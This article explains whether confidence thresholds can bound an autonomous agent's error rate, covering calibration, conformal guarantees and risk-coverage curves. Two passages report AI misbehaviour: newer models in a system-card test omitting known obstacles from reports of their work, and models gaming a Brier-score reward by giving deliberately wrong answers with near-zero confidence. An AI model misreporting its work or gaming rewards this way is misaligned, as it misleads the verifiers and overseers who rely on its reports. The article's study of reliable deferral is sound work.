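# Can a confidence threshold bound the error rate of an autonomous agent's actions?

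## What a confidence threshold does and which error rates it could bound

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence score at which an autonomous agent, a software system that carries out tasks by itself, may act without asking anyone. The agent gives each action it proposes a score, which should be higher when the action is more likely to be right. If the score is below the threshold, the agent defers by stopping, asking a person or handing the case to a reviewer. Operators often promise that such a rule will keep errors under a set rate, such as 1%. To check that promise, we need to know which error rate they mean. They could mean at least three different rates, and for the same agent one can be fifty times another.

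*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses the term "decision gate" for the point where a program either accepts a model's choice or escalates the decision. For example, a payables system may have to pay, hold or reject an invoice. The model returns a probability for each permitted option. The program accepts the most probable option if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise escalates to a stronger model or a person.

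A hypothetical system of this kind has handled 10,000 invoices. The agent paid 7,000 of them on its own, 105 of them wrongly. It deferred the other 3,000 but still had a proposal for each, and 600 of those proposals were wrong.

| | Proposal right | Proposal wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent paid alone | 6,895 | 105 | 7,000 |
| Agent deferred | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| All invoices | 9,295 | 705 | 10,000 |

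Without the threshold, the agent would have made 705 errors. The threshold avoids 600 of them, but reviewers also have to look at 2,400 invoices the agent had right. Ratios like this are common. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method that lets language models decline a question. On average, the same models got only 31.3% of the declined questions wrong when they answered every question.

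### What counts as an action, and as an error

In the invoice case the action is a payment. An agent that works through software tools takes many actions in one task, and some matter far more than others. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) applies a separate gate to each step taken by a small language model that can pass steps to a larger one. A step can run locally, go through a lightweight local check or retry, or go to the larger model. Steps that change or destroy something need a higher score to run locally. If an agent reads a hundred files for each one it deletes, an error rate pooled over all its steps mostly reflects how accurately it reads files.

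The error rate can also vary widely depending on what counts as an error. Liu and Du (2026, *LoMASA*) built an assistant for sales staff and tested it on simulated quotes. After each customer message, the assistant makes a commit decision (commit to a price, commit with conditions, or hold) and decides whether to involve a manager. They chose the threshold on validation data so that at most 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. On the test data, the assistant settled 574 of 1,512 decisions alone, and its commit decision was wrong in 10.6% of them.

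But the right answer, as Liu and Du define it, depends on the next day's costs, which nobody knows when the decision is made. A baseline that applied the pricing policy to today's costs had the same accuracy as the assistant on those 574 decisions, and all of the baseline's errors came from costs that changed overnight. If only commitments whose margin later fell below the policy's floor count as errors, the assistant's error rate is 2.6% instead of 10.6%, so an operator could truthfully report either rate for the same system at the same threshold. Neither rate counts the 42 needless escalations to a manager among the 574 decisions.

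### Three error rates

Back to the invoices, where an error is simply a wrong payment. Dividing the 105 wrong payments by all 10,000 invoices gives the joint error rate, 1.05%. Dividing them by the 7,000 payments the agent made gives the selective error rate, 1.5%. The share of cases on which the agent acts is its action rate, here 70%, and it links the two:

joint error rate = action rate × selective error rate, or 0.0105 = 0.70 × 0.015.

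Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) state the same identity in *Pause and Reflect* for language models that may decline to answer. They call the joint rate the "confident-error rate".

The joint rate suits someone with a budget for losses, because it gives the expected number of wrong payments per 10,000 invoices received. An auditor checking the payments that went out needs the selective rate. Both are reasonable to report, but the joint rate is nearly useless without the action rate. It can never exceed the action rate, so even a bad agent can meet a joint target by acting rarely. For example, an agent that acts on 2% of cases and is always wrong has a joint error rate of 2% and a selective error rate of 100%.

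Smaller gaps between the two error rates appear in real results. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* the joint rate fell by 4.22 percentage points, while accuracy among the answered questions rose by only 2.87 points. The rest of the fall came from declining 12.3% of the questions. Liu and Du's 10.6% error rate drops to about 4% when the errors are divided by all 1,512 decisions. The two rates are nearly equal when an agent acts on almost everything. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gu and colleagues' method declined fewer than 5% and got 90.1% of the rest right, so both error rates were just under 10%.

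The third candidate is the probability that one particular payment is wrong, which neither average gives. Suppose that 6,000 of the 7,000 payments went to known suppliers, with 30 errors, and 1,000 went to new suppliers, with 75 errors. The selective error rate is still 1.5%, but it is 0.5% for known suppliers and 7.5% for new ones. A clerk who relies on the 1.5% for a new supplier's invoice underestimates the chance of error by a factor of five. The payments could be split further by amount, currency or country. The probability for one payment is the chance of error given everything the agent can see about that invoice, and it cannot be estimated by counting past cases because no past case is quite the same.

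This gap exists even when the threshold is set optimally. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) derives the best rule for an operator who wants the agent to act as often as possible while keeping the selective error rate under a target. The rule is a threshold on each case's own probability of error, and that threshold is at or above the target because safe cases offset riskier ones in the average. With a target of 1.5%, the agent may well do best to pay some invoices that have a 4% chance of being wrong.

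### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each case

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal when it holds on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee holds within each group of cases, such as new suppliers, or, in its strongest form, for every input. "At most 1.5% of the agent's payments are wrong" is marginal with respect to suppliers, and the split above satisfies it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) warn in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that an average guarantee in conformal prediction can hold even when one subgroup does worse than promised, because another does better.

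Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of possible answers instead of one, with a stated chance that the set contains the right answer. In that field, "coverage" means this chance. In the older field of selective classification, which studies models that may decline to answer, "coverage" means the share of cases the model accepts. So "95% coverage" could mean that an agent pays 95% of invoices by itself, or that its set of candidate answers contains the right one 95% of the time. Here, "action rate" refers to the first meaning and "set coverage" to the second.

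Set coverage bounds the joint error rate if an agent acts only when its set holds a single answer. Every wrong action is then a case in which the set missed the right answer, so with 95% set coverage the joint error rate is at most 5%. The selective error rate can be much higher, because the misses may be concentrated in the few cases where the agent acts.

Any such guarantee depends on calibration data, which are labelled past cases kept out of training. The operator uses them to set the threshold, usually assuming that past and future cases are exchangeable. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability unchanged. If 1,000 past invoices and the next one to arrive are exchangeable, the new invoice's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, ties aside. Conformal guarantees come from counting those ranks, so they hold even if the model is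 poor.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Invoices drawn at random from a box without putting them back are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability still rules out any distribution shift (a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and the cases met later), such as when a fraudster learns which invoices get through.

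### In expectation, or with high probability

A guarantee in expectation bounds the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples, so the error rate at the threshold chosen from any one sample can still exceed the bound. Suppose nine calibration samples in ten led to a threshold with no errors, and the tenth led to one at which 15% of payments were wrong. The expected error rate would be 1.5%, which meets a 1.5% target, but the operator with the tenth sample would have no way of knowing that their own rate was 15%. The alternative is a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − delta, where delta, the failure probability, is the chance of drawing a calibration sample for which the stated bound is false. With a target error rate (alpha) of 1.5% and a delta of 5%, at most one calibration sample in twenty would give a threshold whose true error rate is above 1.5%.

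According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, when the scores have no ties, the true set coverage after calibration on n cases follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − alpha and variance alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2). At a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 point with 999. For the standard method, which calibrates on data held out from training, the high-probability version of the guarantee also requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable.

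Real logs often fail that test. Liu and Du's 1,512 test decisions come from only 500 sales episodes. All the decisions in an episode share the same next-day cost, so Liu and Du resample whole episodes to get their error bars.

A guarantee that the error rate stays below a limit with probability 1 − delta still allows the expected error rate to exceed that limit, as Hulsman (2022) shows in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. If the error rate is at most 1.5% with probability 95%, the expected rate could in principle be 6.4%, because the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate in the remaining 5% of samples. That is the worst case, and actual procedures do better, but anyone claiming a bound should state whether it applies to the expected error rate or holds with probability 1 − delta.

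Both concern the true error rate on future cases, not the observed rate in the operator's log. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two. The observed selective error rate is an estimate of the true rate, and the guarantee has to bound the true rate. The 105 in 7,000 is the observed rate for those invoices.

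### From character readers to language-model agents

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, and wanted them to reject a character instead of guessing. Chow derived the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Errors were counted over all characters, so this was a joint error rate. Chow published a second paper in 1970, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

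Chow's rule is to accept the most probable answer if its probability is at least 1 − t, and to reject otherwise. The number t can come from costs. If a review costs $6 and a wrong payment costs $400, then t is 6/400, or 0.015, and the agent should pay when it is at least 98.5% sure. The 1970 paper also proves a bound. Write E for the joint error rate and A for the action rate. Then

E ≤ t × A ≤ t.

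Under Chow's assumptions, each accepted case has a probability of at most t of being wrong. The selective error rate is the average of these probabilities, so it is also at most t. A confidence threshold of 98.5% therefore keeps all three error rates at or below 1.5%, including the one for a single payment.

This requires the score to be the true probability of being right, given all of the machine's input. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the statistics behind such probabilities are hard to get. Calibration is a weaker condition, requiring only that a fraction s of all cases scored s are right. A calibrated score still bounds the selective error rate, but not the probability of error on a single payment.

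Later researchers have mostly tried to do without the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory of selective classification in 2010. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to use a labelled sample to choose which of a trained network's cases to accept, so that the selective error rate stays under a given target with probability 1 − delta, for a given delta. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that each guarantee in this line of work covers only one target, fixed in advance.

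Conformal prediction developed separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to papers by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders in 1999, with related ideas in statistics from the 1940s.

Researchers applied confidence thresholds to language models relatively late. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) cites work from 2023 onwards in which a model refuses to answer if its confidence is below a threshold. The paper applies the same idea to groups of models that deliberate before they act or defer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples repeated answers from an agent and calibrates on how much they agree.

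Many thresholds in current agents carry no guarantee. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) compares a conformal gate with simpler ones, including a fixed cut-off of 0.95 and a cut-off tuned until 95% of the accepted answers were right. That 95% was measured on the tuning data and isn't guaranteed to hold for new cases. Liu and Du's assistant and *Do I Need the Cloud?* also use tuned thresholds.

Chow's inequality is sufficient when an agent's scores are true probabilities. The operator of a real agent, however, has scores of unknown quality and a limited number of labelled cases. Which of the three error rates can a threshold bound under these conditions, in expectation or with probability 1 − delta, and what must be true of future cases for the bound to hold?

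## Checking whether the agent's confidence is calibrated

A calibrated score bounds the selective error rate, but how well calibrated an agent's score is depends partly on its source. For an agent built on a language model, the score can come from the model's token probabilities, a confidence number in the model's output, agreement between repeated samples, a separate verifier, or a probe on the model's hidden states.

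### Where the score comes from

Confidence scores based on token probabilities take the least computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a score that is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the whole response and needs no second call to the model. But this score mostly measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose a payment instruction has 200 tokens, of which 199 have a probability of 1 and one digit of the account number has a probability of 0.3. The score is 99.4%. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models, which is why Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested only open-weight models in *Last Step Matters*.

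The operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes a few extra tokens. But the percentages bunch together, and a threshold can't separate cases that share a score. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Fable 5's scores were more spread out. When *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used stated confidence to decide when an agent should call a tool, three of the five cut-offs gave identical results because of ties. One way to avoid ties is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the token "True" as the score, as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does, but this again requires token probabilities.

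With any model, the operator can have the model propose an action several times and use the share of proposals that match as the confidence score. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) gives 5 to 10 as the usual number of samples, and the computation required rises in proportion. Ten samples allow at most ten different scores, and a model that misreads an invoice the same way every time still scores 100%.

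Li and colleagues compared these three kinds of score on research tasks that required many web searches. They measured each by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance level. Confidence stated at the last step averaged 0.85 over five models and three benchmarks. Perplexity, a token-probability measure, ranged from 0.48 to 0.85. Agreement over eight runs, tested on two of the models, usually did worse than confidence stated in a single run. The exception was a benchmark of expert exam questions, where one agreement measure beat stated confidence for both models.

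A verifier is a second model, or a second copy of the same one, that judges the finished work. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compares several versions. In one, the verifier reads the agent's whole trajectory and gives a percentage. In another, it gives ten yes-or-no verdicts, and the share of yeses is the score. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used copies of the same model to review proposed software patches, at about $0.23 per task. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before judging the patch raised the cost to $0.52. Without that instruction, reviewers often passed patches that only looked plausible. One gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line patch that failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would still drop the new field, and gave the same patch 25%.

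A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model so that its activations better indicate whether an answer is right, then fit a logistic regression to them. Computing each score takes a single dot product and no measurable time. At equal deferral rates, this method left fewer wrong answers than the standard scores in five of six comparisons. However, the operator needs the model's weights and labelled data, and *HARISSA* cites earlier work in which such probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

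### What exact calibration buys

Suppose the score is exactly calibrated. Let S be the score and t the threshold itself (Chow's t was one minus the threshold). A case with score S is then wrong with probability 1 − S, averaged over all cases that share that score. The agent acts when S is at least t, so its selective error rate is the average of these probabilities over the cases it acts on:

selective error rate = average of (1 − S) over cases with S ≥ t ≤ 1 − t.

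The inequality holds because every case in the average has a score of at least t. Even an inaccurate model satisfies the same bound if its scores are calibrated, but those scores will rarely reach the threshold.

Here is one way the 7,000 invoices that the agent paid could break down, with a threshold of 96%:

| Score | Supplier | Payments | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Known | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
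| 96% | Known | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 96% | New | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

These scores are calibrated. Of the 2,000 payments scored at 96%, 80 (4%) were wrong. The bound limits the error rate across all payments to 4%, and the actual rate is 1.5% because most payments scored well above the threshold. If the operator had wanted a 1.5% error rate and set the threshold at 98.5% to be safe, the agent would have paid only 5,000 invoices, with an error rate of 0.5%. The bound is valid, but using it to set the threshold can exclude many payments the agent could have made while still meeting the operator's target.

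Even a calibrated agent can have different error rates on cases with the same confidence score. The agent gives 96% confidence to invoices from both new and known suppliers, but is fifteen times as likely to be wrong about those from new suppliers. Any score could cover groups that differ like this, so even exact calibration bounds only the average error rate. This is more likely when the score has few distinct values, since each value covers more cases.

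### Why a small calibration error is not enough

Nobody can confirm exact calibration from a log. If scores have many decimal places, each one may occur only once, and a single case is simply right or wrong. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines it as the average, over all cases, of the absolute gap between the score and the true share of right answers at that score. To estimate it, researchers sort cases into bins by score and compute:

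ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|.

An agent with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1% can still be overconfident by much more than a point in the cases where it acts, because ECE averages over all cases. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 of 10,000 cases at 99% and gets 89% of them right, while its scores for the other 9,000 are lower and perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 0.1 × 10 points, or 1%. If the threshold is 99%, the agent acts on exactly those 1,000 cases, and 11% of its actions are wrong instead of 1%.

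That is as bad as it can get for this ECE and this action rate. Let A be the action rate. If the average gap among the cases the agent acts on is g, those cases alone contribute A × g to the ECE, so g can't exceed ECE/A. This gives:

selective error rate ≤ (1 − t) + ECE/A.

At an action rate of 70%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1% can add 1.4 percentage points to the selective error rate, which would nearly double a 1.5% target. At an action rate of 10%, it can add 10 points. The joint error rate is the selective error rate multiplied by the action rate, so the ECE can add at most its own size to it, here one point. Whether a given ECE is acceptable therefore depends on which error rate the operator cares about and how often the agent acts.

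All of this applies to the true ECE, which the binned estimate can understate. In a bin from 90% to 100%, for example, half the cases might have a score of 91% and be right 99% of the time, while the other half have a score of 99% and are right 91% of the time. The average score and the accuracy would both be 95%, so the bin would add nothing to the estimate, but a threshold of 99% would still give 9% errors. Ten-point bins would hide the differences that matter for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores are almost all between 90 and 100. A better check is to compare the average score with the accuracy on labelled cases above the threshold the operator intends to use.

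### Recalibration

If scores are badly calibrated, the operator can adjust them with labelled data. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs, called logits, by a constant before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted this constant for GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The best value was 4.1, which brought the ECE to 0.046. With two options, dividing by 4.1 turns a 98% into a 72%, so GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too extreme. A single constant can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't remove a gap confined to the top tenth of cases without changing the rest.

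Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces the scores with the best-fitting set of values that never decrease as the original score rises. Suppose equal numbers of calibration cases had scores of 90%, 95% and 99%, and that 80%, 90% and 88% of them were right. Accuracy drops between the last two groups, so isotonic regression merges them, tying them at 89%. It can also overstate confidence at the top of the range, where the threshold usually is. If the 40 highest-scoring calibration cases are all right, they get a score of 100%, even though an agent with a 5% error rate would get 40 in a row right about 13% of the time.

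Neither method adds any information about which cases are right. According to the survey, even a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. In the invoice example, 9,295 of the agent's 10,000 proposals were right, so an agent that gave every invoice a score of 92.95% would have an ECE of zero. With a threshold of 98.5%, that agent would pay no invoices.

Something similar happened with the software patches. For reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 with Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted logistic curve. This scaling doesn't change how the scores rank the patches, and the reviewers' AUROC was only 0.58. Only 35% of the patches worked, so most of the recalibrated scores were probably close to 35%, and few or no patches would have passed a 90% threshold. How well a score ranks cases therefore matters as much as its calibration,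 because it determines how often the agent can act.

### How well agents predict their own success

Without recalibration, agents overestimate their success on long tasks, often by a factor of two or more. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files. The reviewers could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
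|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Standard reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. Bug-hunting reviewers did so for 45%, so a 70% threshold would still have let nearly half the failures through. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered scores about equally for good and bad patches, an effect that recalibration could have achieved for less money. For the other two models, it lowered scores more for bad patches than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance.

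Those models are about a year old, but newer results still show large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematics problems. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates helped distinguish the problems it could resolve from those it couldn't, but they were far too high on average to use as probabilities. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66.

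An agent's confidence doesn't reliably become more accurate as it gets further into a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on an easier set of software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, but the fall was a poor guide to the outcome. Claude's confidence dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. For GPT, the size of the drop had no significant relationship with success.

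Li and colleagues' research agents were poor at predicting whether they would succeed until the end of a run. Halfway through, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes their confidence in the old line irrelevant. At the last step, stated confidence was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed.

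Confidence at the end of a run works well for web research (0.85) but badly for software patches (0.51 to 0.58). Perhaps this is because a research agent that hasn't found its answer has plenty of evidence of the failure in its search history, whereas a wrong patch can look just like a right one to a reviewer who can't run it. The set-ups differ in other ways too, so an operator shouldn't assume that either result applies to invoices.

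A verifier also depends on what the agent reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the company's summary, relayed by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. These tests did not measure calibration. But if an agent couldn't open a purchase order and doesn't mention it, a verifier that reads only the agent's report will give the payment too high a confidence score. A threshold that worked with the older model could then let through more errors with a newer one.

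### Letting the model apply the threshold

The operator could also tell the model to act only when its confidence is high enough, instead of having software compare the score with the threshold. This can work only if the model's confidence affects its actions, and there is good evidence that it does.

Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after a few failures, but none stopped being overconfident.

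Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects how often it abstains. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and shifted its internal activations while it answered. They shifted them along a vector, the difference between the model's average activations on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not. Shifting activations towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and shifting them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. The confidence of GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B also predicted when they would abstain.

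Abstaining didn't improve accuracy much, though. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.1% when it abstained on more than half of the questions. A model can use its confidence consistently even when that confidence is only loosely related to whether its answers are correct.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 to state a confidence target in the prompt, along with a scoring rule that makes it worth following. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set out the rule. With a target of t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

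p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points. For an operator who wants the agent to be 98.5% sure before it pays an invoice, the penalty is about 66 points.

To apply the rule, a model has to know p and follow the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues tried a similar instruction, without the points, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o was too cautious. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma was not cautious enough and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. If wording can affect abstention this much, the operator should compare confidence with the threshold in software and treat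 an instruction in the prompt as an extra precaution.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's attempts and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A reward based on the Brier score subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

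Tan and colleagues show that using the Brier score alone as a reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right that states 60% confidence loses 0.24 points on average. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states a confidence near zero, it loses almost nothing. Adding one point for each right answer removes this incentive. The honest attempt then earns 0.36 points on average, or p² in general, where p is the chance of being right, so the model gains by being right more often as well as by stating its confidence accurately. They also found that models game the reward this way on real datasets when it allows them to.

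Calibrating an agent also requires choosing which outcome its confidence should predict. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewards the confidence an agent states at each step according to whether the whole task eventually succeeds. The agent attempts each task several times to provide the successes and failures. For a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, this method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

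Calibration gained in training can be weaker on unfamiliar cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to state better-calibrated confidence and combined this with repeated sampling. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data it fell from 30.5% to 18.2%, still above the 17.6% measured on familiar data before fine-tuning.

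These are large improvements, but an operator aiming for a 1.5% error rate needs much better calibration. With an ECE of 0.12 and an action rate of 70%, the selective error rate could be as much as 17 percentage points higher than the confidence scores imply.

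## Plotting how errors fall as the agent acts less often

An operator with labelled cases can check the agent's scores by trying every possible threshold on those cases and counting the errors at each one. Plotting the results gives a risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means the selective error rate and "coverage" means the action rate.

To draw it, the operator sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest and starts with a threshold so high that the agent acts only on the first case. They then lower the threshold one case at a time, and at each step divide the errors so far by the cases so far. Here is the calculation for ten invoices, three of which the agent got wrong:

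| Score | Proposal | Action rate | Errors so far | Selective error rate | Same, with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 93% | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 86% | Right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 80% | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
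| 71% | Right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 60% | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

If the operator wants at most 15% errors, a threshold of 86% lets the agent act on seven of the ten invoices. A stricter threshold can raise the selective error rate. Moving from 86% to 97% defers four more invoices, all of which the agent had right, so the selective error rate rises from 14.3% to 33.3%. The joint error rate stays at 10%, and raising the threshold can never increase it.

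The last column assumes a perfect ranking, in which every right proposal scores higher than every wrong one. Let q be the agent's accuracy when it acts on everything, and A the action rate. With a perfect ranking, the error rate is zero until A reaches q, and 1 − q/A after that. In the larger example, where 9,295 of 10,000 proposals were right, a perfect ranking would let the agent pay about 94% of invoices at an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 70% under the actual ranking.

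### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective error rate over all action rates. For the ten invoices, this area is 0.187. A perfect ranking would give 0.065, and a random ranking would give 0.30 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

The area depends on the agent's accuracy as well as on its ranking. To compare scores across models of different accuracy, Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, also report a normalised area, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the ten invoices it is

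(0.187 − 0.065) / (0.30 − 0.065) = 0.52.

Conventions for drawing the curve differ. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* starts every curve at 100% error and joins the points with straight lines, which would give an area of 0.22 for the same ten invoices. With a thousand cases, the choice of convention would barely change the area.

### Ranking and calibration

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. If the operator subtracts 20 points from all ten scores and lowers the threshold from 86% to 66%, the agent still acts on the same seven invoices with the same error rate. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the curve unchanged.

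*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout exactly when it has the better ROC curve throughout. The ROC curve plots the share of right cases that score above the threshold against the share of wrong cases that do, and the area under it is the AUROC.

A calibrated score can therefore have a nearly flat curve. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a token-probability score for the small model TinyLlama had an expected calibration error of only 0.040 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model got 73.5% of all questions wrong. Deferring the 20% with the lowest scores reduced the error rate on the rest to 72.2%, and deferring the lowest-scoring half reduced it to 70.2%.

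How well an agent's confidence ranks its cases can greatly affect how much human review it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on audits of patient records, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which audits a clinician should check. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the agent and reviewers together to qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Each agent had its own threshold, so a simple rescaling of either agent's confidence would not have changed these review rates. Most of the gap probably comes from ranking, though with 750 cases some of it could be chance.

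No threshold can remove errors that share the top score. In the invoice example, the 5,000 payments with the top score had an error rate of 0.5%, so the curve can't go below that unless the agent stops paying altogether.

New information can help separate payments with the same score, which a threshold can't do. Half of the 2,000 payments scored at 96% went to known suppliers and half to new ones, where nearly all the errors were. If the operator wants to pay 6,000 invoices and needs only half of these 2,000, picking them at random gives an expected error rate of 1.1% across the 6,000. Picking the ones to known suppliers lowers it to 0.5%.

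### The gap between real and perfect curves

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real curves fall short of perfect ones. They define the gap at a given action rate as the accuracy of a perfect ranking minus the accuracy the classifier actually achieves on the cases it accepts. They trace it to five sources:

- **Noise.** Even the best possible classifier can't predict some outcomes from the input.
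- **A limited model.** The classifier makes mistakes that the best possible one would avoid.
- **Ranking error.** The accepted cases are less likely to be right than the best set of the same size.
- **Sampling error.** The test set is finite. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
- **Practical flaws.** These are mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The sum of these terms doesn't work as an error budget, although Rabanser and Papernot present it as an upper bound on the gap. Suppose a classifier always answers yes, and yes is right 30% of the time whatever the input. By their formulas, the noise term is 30 points and the model and ranking terms are zero, but the gap at a 30% action rate is 70 points. The bound holds if the model term instead measures the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, but then the first two terms already add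 up to the whole selective error rate, which can't be smaller than the gap. The terms are more useful as a guide to what might be wrong.

In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three image classifiers but left the gap almost unchanged. The same happened with the language model Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their outputs reorders the cases.

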